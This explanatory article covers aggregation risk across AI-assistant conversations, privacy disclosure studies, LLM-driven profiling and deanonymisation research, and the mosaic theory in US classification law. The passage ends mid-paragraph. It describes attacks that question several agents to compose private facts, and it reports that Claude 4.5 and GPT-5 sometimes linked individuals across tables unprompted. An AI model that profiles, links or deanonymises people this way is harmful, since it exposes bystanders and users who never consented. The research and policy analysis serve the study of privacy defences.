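# Aggregation risk when one AI system converses with millions of people

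## Where separate conversations can meet

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot to draft letters, fix code, plan trips and ask about symptoms. Along the way they share small facts about themselves, their employers and people they know. Few of these facts are secrets. Aggregation means combining separately held pieces of information so that together they reveal more than each does alone. The risk is that a person or system does this with facts from conversations that users thought of as separate.

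If one employee of a firm asks an assistant how to word a letter about notice periods, and another asks how to end a warehouse lease early, neither reveals much alone. A reader of both conversations might guess that the firm is about to close a site. Whether there is such a reader depends mostly on where the text goes after the employees send it.

### One model, many copies

A language model produces an assistant's replies. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers (often many billions) that determine how it responds to a given text. The provider, the company that runs the assistant and holds its records, loads the same weights onto many machines, and each machine serves whichever users are routed to it.

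A session is one conversation between a user and the assistant. Each time the user sends a message, the provider's software combines its standing instructions, the conversation so far, any files or search results, and the new message into one text, called the context. The context window is the limit on the length of this text. The model computes its reply from the context and its weights, which do not change when it answers. The assistant can refer to something the user typed an hour ago because the software supplies the whole conversation again with each new message, perhaps to a different machine.

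By default, the model handles each conversation separately rather than as a single mind listening to everybody at once. A copy working on a message from a nurse in Leeds has no access to what an accountant in Osaka typed a second earlier, even if the same chip is processing both. Information can pass between them only if somebody has built a path for it or left one open by accident.

The provider usually keeps a log of the text and time of each session and the account it came from. The logged conversations of many users together make up the pooled record.

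That record draws on a very large number of people. CTV News reported OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 that it had passed one billion active users, after reaching 900 million a week in late February. In September the company put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion a week, and Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, gave the same figure in early December. The number of distinct people is probably lower. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers described a counting method that identifies logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). This method counts people twice if they have two accounts, or if they clear their cookies and come back. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

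The double counting illustrates a difficulty for any attempt at aggregation, which is establishing that two records concern the same person, organisation or event. This is called linkage, and counting accounts and cookies does not involve it.

### Five meeting places

Information from different sessions can come together in five places.

1. Account memory consists of notes or past chats that an assistant reuses in later sessions of the same user. The model receives them whenever the software copies them into a new context, and the user, the provider and anyone who gets into the account may be able to read them as well.
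2. Shared memory is stored information that one assistant reuses across several users, for example the members of a team at work. Something one member typed can turn up in a reply to another, so every member is a potential reader, as is the provider and often the employer.
3. The provider's logs and analytics take in the text of sessions, together with the labels, summaries and counts that software derives from it. The provider's authorised staff and programs can read them, and so can anyone who compels the provider to hand over a copy or steals one.
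4. The weights after further training carry traces of the conversations in the training data, and now and then a passage word for word. Nobody can open the weights and read them like a file, but everyone who uses the new model is querying them, and a memorised passage can come out in a stranger's session.
5. Shared serving hardware and caches handle text from many sessions on the same machines, and a cache keeps some intermediate results for a while so that a later request with the same opening runs faster. No user should be able to read another user's data there, but whoever operates the machines may have access, and a bug or a measurable difference in response time can reveal something to an outsider.

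Account memory does the most linking with the least effort, because everything in it comes from one account. It also covers more of people's lives than it used to. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026), OpenAI announced that it was releasing "dots" to Plus subscribers worldwide. These assistants learn what matters to a user, work across the user's apps and look for ways to help before the user asks. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, which requires access to both the purchase and the price. In another, a dot helps rearrange shifts at a volunteer event, so it handles the schedules of people who may never have used ChatGPT.

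Those volunteers are bystanders, people described in someone else's conversation. Bystanders have no account memory to inspect and no setting to switch off.

A provider can remove a chat more fully from its logs than from a model's weights. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues note in *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025) that a company can delete a chat from its database and exclude it from future training, and still run a model that carries traces of it. Those traces can last until the company retrains the model from scratch, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Users seem not to know this. The researchers surveyed 211 regular users of AI assistants in the UK and found that only 7% had opted out of having their data used for training, and that many believed a provider could make the model unlearn their information later.

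### Who could hold the combined view

By default, each copy of an AI system works from a single session, so the system itself is the least likely holder of a combined view of many people's conversations, although it is the one people tend to imagine. It can gain that view through memory or training, or when someone puts other people's conversations into its context and asks what they have in common. In that last case, whoever gave the instruction has the combined view as much as the system does.

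The provider already has access to the pooled record, unless it has built the service to prevent this. It also has the account details and timestamps that make linkage easier, so the obstacles to aggregation are mainly its own rules, the law and the cost. According to *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, platforms vary in how much internal access they allow to conversation histories, and many compile trends in the kinds of conversations people are having.

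A state or a litigant usually has no conversations to start with and has to demand them. According to the same post, courts and authorities in many jurisdictions may be able to order the release of specific conversations for criminal investigations, employer audits, regulatory oversight or civil discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Such an order yields much less than the whole pool, but a litigant who already knows what to look for may need only a few conversations, and may have other documents to read alongside them.

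An intruder with a stolen password can read one account and its memory, while an intruder with access to the provider's storage could read every user's records. A study of 300 AI tools reportedly found confidential information in more than 4% of prompts and 20% of uploaded files. If those figures are roughly right, uploaded files may be a better target than prompts.

### What people disclose

How much any of these holders could learn depends on what people type. The most useful evidence comes from *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026), which studied conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had shared through public web links. Search engines had indexed many of these links and web archives had kept copies. The backlash when this came out suggests that many users had not understood how public a shared chat was. In August 2025 the researchers found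 123,961 links and retrieved 102,627 conversations. They could analyse 100,342 of them (87,035 from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Gemini and 2,571 from Copilot).

The researchers discarded the assistants' replies and kept what the users had written. Pattern-matching software picked out items with a fixed format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and replaced each with a coded placeholder. A language model then searched the text for disclosures without a fixed format, such as an illness or an employer, and sorted them under 44 codes. It also scored each disclosure on how sensitive it was, how well it identified a person, and whether it gave the actual detail or only mentioned it.

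The model found at least one private disclosure in 8.1% of conversations (8,131). The rate was about 7% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 37% for Copilot, though the Copilot sample is small and its users may share different kinds of chats. Location was the most common category, with 3,485 cases, followed by profile details such as names, jobs and family (2,217). Financial details (447), health (327) and passwords or other access credentials (250) were much rarer.

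Disclosures were more common in long conversations. Of 2,036 conversations that the researchers had split into pieces because of their length, 20% contained a disclosure, about two and a half times the overall rate. Some increase is expected, since a longer text has more places for a disclosure to occur and for the model to raise a false alarm, which would flag the whole conversation. These effects less easily explain why disclosures clustered near the end. Of 1,182 disclosures in long conversations, 60.0% fell in the last quarter of the conversation, compared with 12.6% in the first, 12.1% in the second and 15.3% in the third.

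People may become less guarded as they grow comfortable. Mollaeefar and colleagues discuss theories of intimacy that support this reading, but they concede that the pattern could equally come from the structure of the task, with people giving general background first and specifics later. The quarters also divide each chat by number of messages, not words, so if people tend to paste in their longest material near the end, that alone would raise the figure for the last quarter. The cause matters less for aggregation than the fact that the opening of a long chat is a poor guide to what the whole chat contains.

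To test the model's judgements, three privacy experts checked 200 conversations by hand. The model's judgement matched their majority verdict in 77.5% of cases. Of the 83 conversations it had flagged, 14 were false alarms, and the experts found disclosures in 31 of the 117 it had passed as clean. The model flagged location about twice as often as the experts did, often because of a bare city name, and it caught well under two thirds of the profile details the experts found. Location's first place in the ranking is therefore doubtful.

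The overall rate is more likely too low than too high. Mollaeefar and colleagues call it a lower bound because people had considered these chats fit to share and presumably keep more private ones to themselves. The analysis also left out uploaded files, which in several of the hand-checked cases were confidential documents such as CVs and medical prescriptions. It had no categories for religion, politics or sexual orientation. Very roughly, if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week and 8% of those contained a disclosure, there would be nearly 100 million conversations with disclosures every week.

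In some of the hand-checked chats, the private detail came from the assistant's reply. For instance, account memory had carried a fact from an earlier conversation into a later one, and the user then posted the later conversation on the web.

The study also gives an idea of the time and hardware needed to read conversations in bulk. The researchers ran a freely available model with 20 billion weights on one machine with a single graphics card. They reported a processing time of 218.8 hours, or about nine days, though their stated speed of 310 conversations an hour would make it closer to two weeks. An intruder or a litigant with a hundred thousand chats would therefore not need a large team of people to read them.

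Of the disclosures, 76.1% scored as low risk, typically because they were isolated details that did little to identify anyone. That score rates a detail by what it reveals within its own conversation. A city, an employer or an approximate age may be harmless there but still considerably narrow down who the person is for someone who has their other conversations, or their colleagues'. Mollaeefar and colleagues note that usernames, email addresses and phone numbers can be used to link datasets, and they found 829 cases of contact information alone. They did not try to link the conversations, so their figures show how many details people disclosed but not how many of those details could be combined.

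## How harmless facts combine into a secret

Turning scattered remarks into a discovery means extracting facts from the text, linking those that concern the same person, organisation or event, and then inferring something that none of the texts states. Suppose that one message mentions a night shift, another the price of parking at the city hospital, and a third an exam on drug doses. Extraction yields these three facts. Linkage establishes that the same person wrote all three messages, which is easy if they came from one account and may be impossible otherwise. One can then infer that the writer is probably training to be a nurse.

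Inference and aggregation often occur together, but each can happen alone. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. From that one message, a model could guess her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and the state of her health.

Aggregation without inference looks more like a search. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe how ChatGPT's deep research feature, which reads many web pages to answer one question, found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment inside a page's code, without having to deduce anything. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions, so the name is useful to a thief who also has the owner's email address. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls it inference when a single response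 is enough to deduce the hidden fact, and composition, its word for aggregation, when it takes two or more.

People are bad at judging what a single message gives away. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short texts, each of which allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes, such as age, income or place of birth. The participants did little better than chance at identifying the attribute, and their attempts to hide it by rewriting the text succeeded in 28% of cases. Judging the risk of aggregation is harder, because people would also need to know what others had typed.

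### How few facts single out one person

Information theory measures identifying information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the candidates in half. The world has about 8.3 billion people, and halving that number 33 times leaves roughly one, so about 33 bits are enough to single out anybody. If a fraction p of people share a trait, learning that someone has it provides log₂(1/p) bits. Someone's sex gives about one bit, and their birthday without the year gives about 8.5.

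Most searches start from a smaller group. In a city of one million people, identifying one person takes about 20 bits of information, which four ordinary traits can provide. The traits and frequencies here are invented.

| Trait | Share of residents | Bits | Residents who still match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at the hospital | 1 in 50 | 5.6 | 20,000 |
| Works nights | 1 in 40 | 5.3 | 500 |
| Sings in a choir | 1 in 25 | 4.6 | 20 |
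| Is vegetarian | 1 in 20 | 4.3 | 1 |

Multiplying the frequencies gives 1/50 × 1/40 × 1/25 × 1/20 = 1/1,000,000, or one expected match in the city on average. If the searcher already knows that the person lives there, about one *other* resident on average will have the same four traits, and the chance that nobody else does is about 37%. A fifth independent trait that 1 in 20 people share would raise that chance to about 95%.

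Multiplying the frequencies of traits is right only if the traits are independent, and hospital work and night work are not. The correct method is to multiply the frequency of the first trait by the frequency of the second among people who have the first. If half of the 20,000 hospital workers work nights, those two traits leave 10,000 people instead of 500, and all four leave 20 people instead of one. Once someone is known to work at the hospital, learning that they work nights adds one bit of information rather than 5.3. Correlation can also make a combination rarer than the product of the frequencies, as with a 19-year-old who is widowed.

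A few facts can distinguish most people in a real population. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and gender is unique for 87% of people in the United States. A ZIP code typically covers thousands of people, but 80 years of birth dates and two sexes make more than 58,000 combinations, so few residents share the same one. The paper also cites a study of mobile phone records in which four points in place and time singled out 95% of people.

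### Facts that carry nothing alone

Each trait in the city example shortens the list, so an alert reader might notice the danger growing. But two facts can reveal nothing about a secret separately and still reveal all of it when combined. The standard example uses the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.

Let A and B be the results of two fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and let the secret be S = A XOR B. Learning that A is 1 reveals nothing about S, because B is equally likely to be 0 (so S is 1) or 1 (so S is 0). Learning only B also reveals nothing, but someone who knows both can calculate S. Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Here, I(S;A) = 0 and I(S;B) = 0, but I(S;A,B) = 1.

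Suppose Ana and Ben vote in secret on a committee. One colleague lets slip that Ana voted yes, and another that Ana and Ben voted differently. If each vote was a toss-up, neither remark alone reveals anything about Ben's vote, but anyone who hears both knows that he voted no. Even a perfect filter that checked messages one at a time for signs of Ben's vote would pass both remarks.

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses mutual information to measure how much the final output of a chain of AI agents reveals about private data that no agent passed on directly. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) built 119 scenarios that divided information among several agents so that no agent could work out the answer alone. For example, one agent had customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance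 claims. By questioning all three, an attacker could learn that John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and infer that he was probably worried about his heart.

The attacking model succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases when the other agents had no special defence. That is closer to an upper bound than a typical rate, because Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask. Telling each agent to guess the questioner's motives blocked up to 97% of sensitive queries, but harmless requests then succeeded only 53–62% of the time. Letting the agents see one another's past queries and giving each of them a veto was a better compromise, which blocked 86–90% of sensitive queries while harmless requests succeeded 66–70% of the time. To detect aggregation this way, the agents must keep a combined record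 of the questions themselves.

### Four questions and a merger

The secret can also belong to an organisation. In an invented example, four employees of two firms, Marlow Instruments and Tarn Optics, each ask the same AI assistant an ordinary question within a fortnight, using separate accounts.

1. An analyst in Marlow's finance department asks how to compare two offers for a £300 million loan, which the firm would draw on 15 March.
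2. A personnel officer at Marlow asks how to write a single contract for staff who now work either 40 or 36 hours a week.
3. A lawyer at Tarn asks how to find the customer contracts that require the customer's consent if the supplier changes owner.
4. The assistant to Tarn's chief executive asks for a quiet hotel in Alderbridge with a meeting room for twelve on 14 March.

Each question has an ordinary explanation, such as a new factory, a tidier set of contracts, a routine legal review or a sales trip. Extraction yields some dates, a sum of money, a place and two figures for weekly working hours. The employees' email addresses link the questions within each firm. Two public facts help link the firms to each other, since Marlow has its head office in Alderbridge and Tarn's job adverts offer a 36-hour week. The likely inference is that Marlow and Tarn are about to merge, that they will announce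 it around 15 March, and that Marlow is borrowing to pay for it. None of the four employees mentioned a merger, and some of them may not know about it.

A rough calculation shows how weak evidence adds up. Suppose the chance that these two firms are about to merge is 1 in 10,000 before anyone reads the questions. Suppose also that a coming merger makes the loan question 20 times as likely, the working-hours question 10 times, the contracts question 30 times and the hotel question 15 times. The contracts question, the strongest evidence of the four, would alone raise the chance of a merger to about 0.3%. If only a merger would connect the four questions, the ratios multiply to 90,000 and the chance rises to about 90%. As with the hospital workers, correlation can weaken the result. A new factory might explain both of Marlow's questions, and if their combined ratio is 20 instead of 200, the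 chance is only about 47%.

Account memory would not combine these questions, because they came from four accounts. Shared memory within each firm could combine at most two of them, but the provider's log contains all four. The same reasoning underlies the mosaic theory, the legal argument that a collection of facts can deserve protection even when no single fact in it does.

### People who never typed anything

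A profile can build up in the same way around someone who has never used the service. Nadia, for example, has no account with any AI assistant. Her sister asks how to support someone through a second round of fertility treatment, her manager asks how to word a warning about missed Friday mornings, and a friend asks for ideas for Nadia's fortieth birthday in June. If all three give her name and town, someone who reads their conversations can work out her age, that she is having fertility treatment, and that the treatment is probably the reason for her absences, a reason her manager does not know.

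Social networks raised this problem long before AI assistants did. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) describes "full shadow profiles", which a network can build for people without accounts by noting which members list them as contacts. The study used data from Friendster, an early social network. It treated some users as members and the rest as outsiders, and used the members' contact lists to predict the outsiders' sexual orientation.

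Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, measured how much people's contacts reveal about them. They collected about 31 million posts from 13,905 Twitter users, centred on 927 people and the 15 accounts that each of them mentioned most. They then estimated the highest accuracy any method could achieve in predicting a person's next word. The average was about 53% using the person's own past posts, and posts by eight or nine contacts gave the same accuracy without them. Extrapolating beyond 15 contacts, they estimated a limit of about 61% from contacts alone and 64% from the contacts and the person together. They concluded that someone's contacts provide about 95% of the achievable accuracy.

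The 95% is an extrapolated limit on how accurately words can be guessed, not the share of a person's private facts that friends reveal. Even posts by unrelated users reached a limit of about 51%, since people write in the same language and discuss the same news. Contacts supply about three quarters of the improvement over strangers, which is still a lot for someone who has posted nothing.

### The Strava heat map

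Aggregation can expose a secret without identifying anybody. In November 2017 Strava, whose app records runs and bike rides by GPS, published a world map of its users' exercise. According to Inverse, the map combined more than a billion activities from 27 million users. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old Australian student, noticed that it showed US military bases.

Fortune (2018) explained that the bases stood out because almost the only people with expensive fitness trackers in a war zone are soldiers and aid workers. In North America and Europe, so many people record their exercise that the map is hard to read by eye. After Ruser's post, a journalist found a base in Niger that appeared as a lone white dot in a dark area. Each soldier had only recorded some exercise, but together their records showed the bases and possible patrol routes.

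Strava responded that the map was an aggregated and anonymised view of the data, according to IAPP's *20-year-old student behind Strava heatmap discovery*. Removing names gives individuals some protection, but it doesn't hide a location that a group's combined activity reveals. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a published result, would not hide a base either if hundreds of soldiers ran around it. Individuals were not entirely safe, though. Wired reported that researcher Paul Dietrich claimed to have used public data from Strava's website to track a French soldier from an overseas deployment back home.

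The map revealed less in other places. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) notes that one of the largest Russian camps on the Ukrainian border barely showed up. At another site, local reporters had already located the headquarters by investigating fake delivery trucks that carried missiles.

### What language models can do with fragments

Ruser could spot the bases by eye, but finding a pattern in text usually took an investigator hours of reading. Several groups have recently measured how much of that work language models can do.

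*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts with a person's name and employer and searches the web in rounds. In each round, a model writes queries, scores the results for relevance and novelty, reads the promising pages, and adds, corrects or deletes profile entries. It then looks for gaps to fill and for conclusions that no single page contains. The researchers tested the program on 30 consenting computer scientists. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, for less than $3. Human experts found about 15, all correct, in 18 minutes. The paper's headline time is under 10 minutes, but the Gemini version averaged about 21. A version with GPT-4o found 70 facts in about five minutes.

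Computer scientists leave an unusually large public trail, so Chen and colleagues ran a second test on 30 volunteers with varied occupations. The program found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. One volunteer had posted from cafés near work in one city, from a second city at weekends, and from expensive restaurants in both. From these posts, the program worked out the weekly commute, the location of the family home and roughly how wealthy the person was. The volunteer was shocked and confirmed all of it.

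Deanonymisation goes in the other direction, from an unnamed text to a name. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent a summary of someone's posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and told it to find the author on the web. The summary contained no names or identifying links. The agent correctly named 226 of 338 users, named the wrong person for 25 and mostly abstained on the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. All of these users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

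To search larger groups, Lermen and colleagues divided the task into four stages. A model extracts details from each person's posts. A search program turns the details into lists of numbers and finds the candidates with the most similar lists. A more capable model then reasons about the shortlist, and a confidence score determines whether the system names someone or abstains. They used the system to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of its guesses were correct, the system found 45% of them, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

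More fragments made the matching much easier. In another test, the researchers tried to match Reddit users' comments about films in one forum with the same users' comments in others. With 90% of guesses correct, the method correctly matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports a newer test with 822 invented interviews, based on real people's web pages so that the right answers were known. The five best set-ups each named 47–48% of the people. Three freely available models named 15–28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest, probably because a professor's field, university and publications are all public and together point to one person.

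Removing names made people only somewhat harder to identify. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews where at least one model had already identified the person. The models' average accuracy fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. A job, a project and a span of years were often enough to identify someone.

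*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of an assistant with many users. The researchers selected 30 conversations with private content from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, masked the names, email addresses and file paths, and gave all 30 to an agent with web access. The agent identified one person by combining an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and the timing of some events. The researchers could confirm the name because the logs came from their own group of at most 12 users. This shows that linkage across sessions can work, but one success in such a small group is weak evidence of how often it would work.

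Ko and colleagues also found that models sometimes linked records without being asked. They gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked a harmless question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 picked out the shared person in 70–80% of cases and GPT-5 in 0–25%. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced the average rates to 7% for Claude 4.5 and zero for GPT-5, but made both slightly less useful for the original task.

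### False matches, base rates and stale facts

Success rates are much lower when researchers do not start with people who are easy to find. Wen and Li also tried to identify the participants in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. They found 43 matches, or 3.4%, but these are uncertain because nobody outside Anthropic has the true names. They counted a match if at least three of four runs gave the same name. This strict rule and the use of smaller models partly explain the low figure, but most participants probably also had less of a public trail than the people behind the invented interviews. Lermen and colleagues matched 9 of 33 scientists in the same dataset, a higher rate, but they had chosen scientists who described their past research.

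Models also name the wrong people. In the six strongest set-ups that Wen and Li tested with web search, only 18–45% of the proposed names were correct. Keeping only the names that a model marked as high-confidence raised this to 89–97%. An attacker can easily discard most of the mistakes this way, but each remaining one identifies somebody who had nothing to do with the text.

The proportion of mistakes depends heavily on how many of the people an attacker is looking for are in the pool at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision, the share of guesses that are correct:

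precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the fraction of people who have a true match in the pool. When a true match exists, T is how often the method finds it and M is how often it picks somebody else. F is how often the method names someone when no match exists. Suppose T = 50% and M = F = 2%. If everyone has a match, 96% of the method's guesses are correct. If only one person in a hundred has a match, 20% of the same method's guesses are correct.

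A stricter threshold helps. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method could still find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This is their least reliable figure, because it requires F to be about one in a million and they tested only 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure such a low rate.

Facts also go out of date. If each of the four traits in the city example has a 10% chance of no longer being true, there is only a 66% chance that all four still are. A search that required all of them would miss the person about a third of the time, and might return someone else who fit. Chen and colleagues' program replaces old entries when it finds newer ones, but users have little reason to correct what they once told an assistant, and they ask many questions on behalf of someone else. When Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 ChatGPT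 users 215 inferences from their own histories, one of the main reasons for discomfort was that an inference misrepresented them. If Marlow and Tarn abandoned their merger on 10 March, the four questions would still be in the log and would still point to a deal on the 15th.

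## The mosaic theory in secrecy law and search law

American courts have argued about aggregation since the 1970s, in two areas of law where it helps opposite sides. In secrecy law, the government uses the mosaic theory to withhold documents that look harmless. In search law, defendants use it to argue that the police need a warrant to collect a long record of someone's movements, even if any passer-by could have seen each one. (Financial analysts use the same name for judging a company from many small facts, which is a separate doctrine.)

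### Secrets made of harmless facts

In *Halkin v. Helms*, opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's interception of their messages. The government refused to confirm or deny that it had intercepted any particular person's messages, and in 1978 a federal appeals court in Washington accepted the refusal. A list of such confirmations and denials could show a foreign intelligence service whom the agency was watching and perhaps how, even though each one seems to reveal little. The judges compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic out of thousands of small, innocent-looking pieces.

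The Supreme Court adopted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two people had asked the CIA who carried out its MKULTRA research into controlling human behaviour, using the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. The Court let the agency withhold the names of institutions as well as researchers, because a knowledgeable observer might identify a researcher from the institution. It added that judges owed great deference to the agency's director, who could see the whole picture when judges could not.

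*Sims* concerned a statute that protects intelligence sources and methods. Classification has its own rule, in section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an "additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. Those standards require that releasing the information could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The four questions from Marlow and Tarn would meet the second condition, since none of them mentions a merger, but a merger of two ordinary firms would not meet the first.

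In July 2008, the US Navy instructed its classifiers to consider classification by compilation because of the large volume of data on its networks and websites. Commenting on those instructions, the Federation of American Scientists called the policy disputed and easily misused, because it requires even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification.

### Quist's puzzle

Classifying the government's compilation of unclassified items achieves little if anyone, including an adversary, can compile the same items. Quist (1991) made this argument in *Classification of Compilations of Information* while working as a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a US government nuclear site in Tennessee.

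A clerk can make some compilations, such as a table of road distances copied from public maps, without understanding their subject. Quist argued that officials should not classify these if every item is unclassified. Other compilations have what Quist called substantive value, because an expert has selected the important items or added a judgement about them. Officials can classify those if the expert's addition is secret, or becomes secret when combined with the rest. Most of the aggregation that matters for AI assistants has substantive value in this sense. Picking Marlow's and Tarn's four questions out of millions takes judgement, and the merger is a conclusion the reader adds.

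For the clerk's kind of compilation, Quist relied on a US Department of Energy principle that nobody may divide classified information so that all the pieces are unclassified. If the picture on a jigsaw is secret, at least one key piece must be secret too. So when a set of unclassified items reveals a secret, somebody has misclassified at least one item and should correct that error rather than classify the whole set. A 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin applied this principle to shipping records. Each record showed a minor quantity, but enough of them together revealed a significant total, so the commission wanted enough records classified that nobody could calculate the total from the rest.

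Items that do no damage separately can do damage together, as the two remarks about Ana's and Ben's votes show. This refutes another of Quist's arguments, that releasing an unclassified item does no damage by definition and any number of zeros adds up to zero. The example is still consistent with the jigsaw principle, since keeping either remark secret would have protected Ben. But whoever makes that decision has to know about both remarks.

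It is also hard to say how large a compilation must be before it needs protection. Quist's later chapter of the same title cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but a list of all 500 is classified. This leaves the status of a list of 23, or of 499, unclear. Some real classification guides had the same flaw. They treated a "substantially complete" inventory of certain communications-security materials as classified without specifying whether that meant 75% of the items or 99%.

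One argument for classifying a compilation is that an adversary would then have to do the work of compiling it. Quist considered an exception for compilations that had required substantial effort but rejected it, partly because copyright and trade-secret law mostly give no credit for labour alone. The case for such an exception is weaker now that software like Chen and colleagues' can do the work very cheaply.

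Courts have been more willing than Quist to accept compilation claims. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter requested readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. An Army regulation described a single unit's ratings as unclassified. The trial judge ordered the release, reasoning that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt very early, and the appeals court sided with the Army, relying on sworn statements from three generals. Quist points out that the Army had by then rewritten the regulation to make each unit's ratings confidential, as the jigsaw principle would have required from the start.

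The Army's reply is interesting because it assumes that somebody was comparing the requests, as Patil and colleagues' AI agents had to do.

In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), the Defense Department had classified bulletins that listed unclassified research reports. The appeals court accepted the compilation theory but sent the case back for more facts, including whether a significant number of the same entries appeared in a catalogue that public libraries held. If they did, an adversary could have used the catalogue to reconstruct much of the compilation.

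### A claim that nobody can disprove

The best-known critique of how agencies use the theory is legal scholar David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). Pozen accepted that adversaries combine fragments of information. But almost any document could be part of some mosaic, and an agency that withholds one on this ground need not produce the other pieces, since they may also be secret, or held by an adversary and unknown to the agency. Pozen called such claims unfalsifiable and argued that they invite overbroad secrecy and conflict with the purpose of the Freedom of Information Act, which is disclosure. He noted that agencies had asserted the theory more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and wanted judges to examine it more closely.

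*Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003) concerned the names of hundreds of people whom the government had detained after the September 11 attacks. Two of three appeals judges let the government withhold the names, accepting that a full list could help terrorist groups reconstruct the course of the investigation. The third, David Tatel, objected that his colleagues were deferring to vague and poorly explained arguments.

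The majority defended deference on much the same grounds as the Supreme Court had in *Sims*. A judge sees a few documents from one lawsuit, while an intelligence agency knows what its adversaries have already learned and what they lack. Wrongful disclosure is also harder to correct than wrongful withholding, since a court can later order a document released but cannot make a foreign government forget one. These are good reasons to doubt that a judge could assemble the mosaic better than the agency, but weaker reasons to excuse the agency from describing it. Congress has allowed judges to inspect disputed records in private, so an agency that can identify which other facts would complete the picture could at least tell the judge.

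### What classification officials say about AI

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the US National Archives, oversees the classification system. Its main guidance on AI, *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (30 March 2026), bars agency staff from entering classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment without the right accreditation. The ban also covers "controlled unclassified information", which is unclassified material that agencies must still safeguard.

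The notice does not mention compilation. The ban applies to what a person types, so if a hundred officials each enter a harmless unclassified fact into a commercial assistant, all of them may comply even if the facts together reveal a secret. The Information Security Oversight Office's guidance on compilation dates from April 2017, and the office's index, *ISOO Notices*, still lists it as current after the AI notice. That guidance covers when a compilation of unclassified information needs a new classification decision and who must make it, according to the summary in the office's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance*. Such a decision requires an official who has seen the compilation, and there may be no such official if the compilation exists only in a company's logs.

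The general idea is familiar inside the government. The Department of Defense training course *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026* warns staff that aggregating unclassified data may make it more sensitive, or even classified.

Adversaries could also exploit documents that the government releases on purpose. Klein (2024) argued in *AI and Declassification* that language models might infer the words behind redactions, or find patterns across thousands of releases that a human analyst would miss. A black box over a phrase reveals its length, and a document released twice, with fewer redactions the second time, supplies correct answers for training a model. The supply of text is also growing, as the State Department's AI tool had already reviewed more than 450,000 diplomatic cables for release. The Public Interest Declassification Board (2026) also made AI-assisted declassification a main topic of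 its annual report to Congress.

Under Quist's rule, classifiers were already supposed to assume that the reader was an expert who knew every related item the government had ever released. In 1991 few such people existed, and an adversary had to choose which documents to study. Klein worried that software makes such a reader easy to obtain, and that something safe to release today may not be safe from next year's models. Klein nevertheless rejected a drastic cut in transparency and proposed that agencies test planned releases against their own language models.

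### From documents to movements

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have usually counted a government action as a search if it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. The police generally need a warrant for a search. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that following a car along public roads with a radio beeper was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car.

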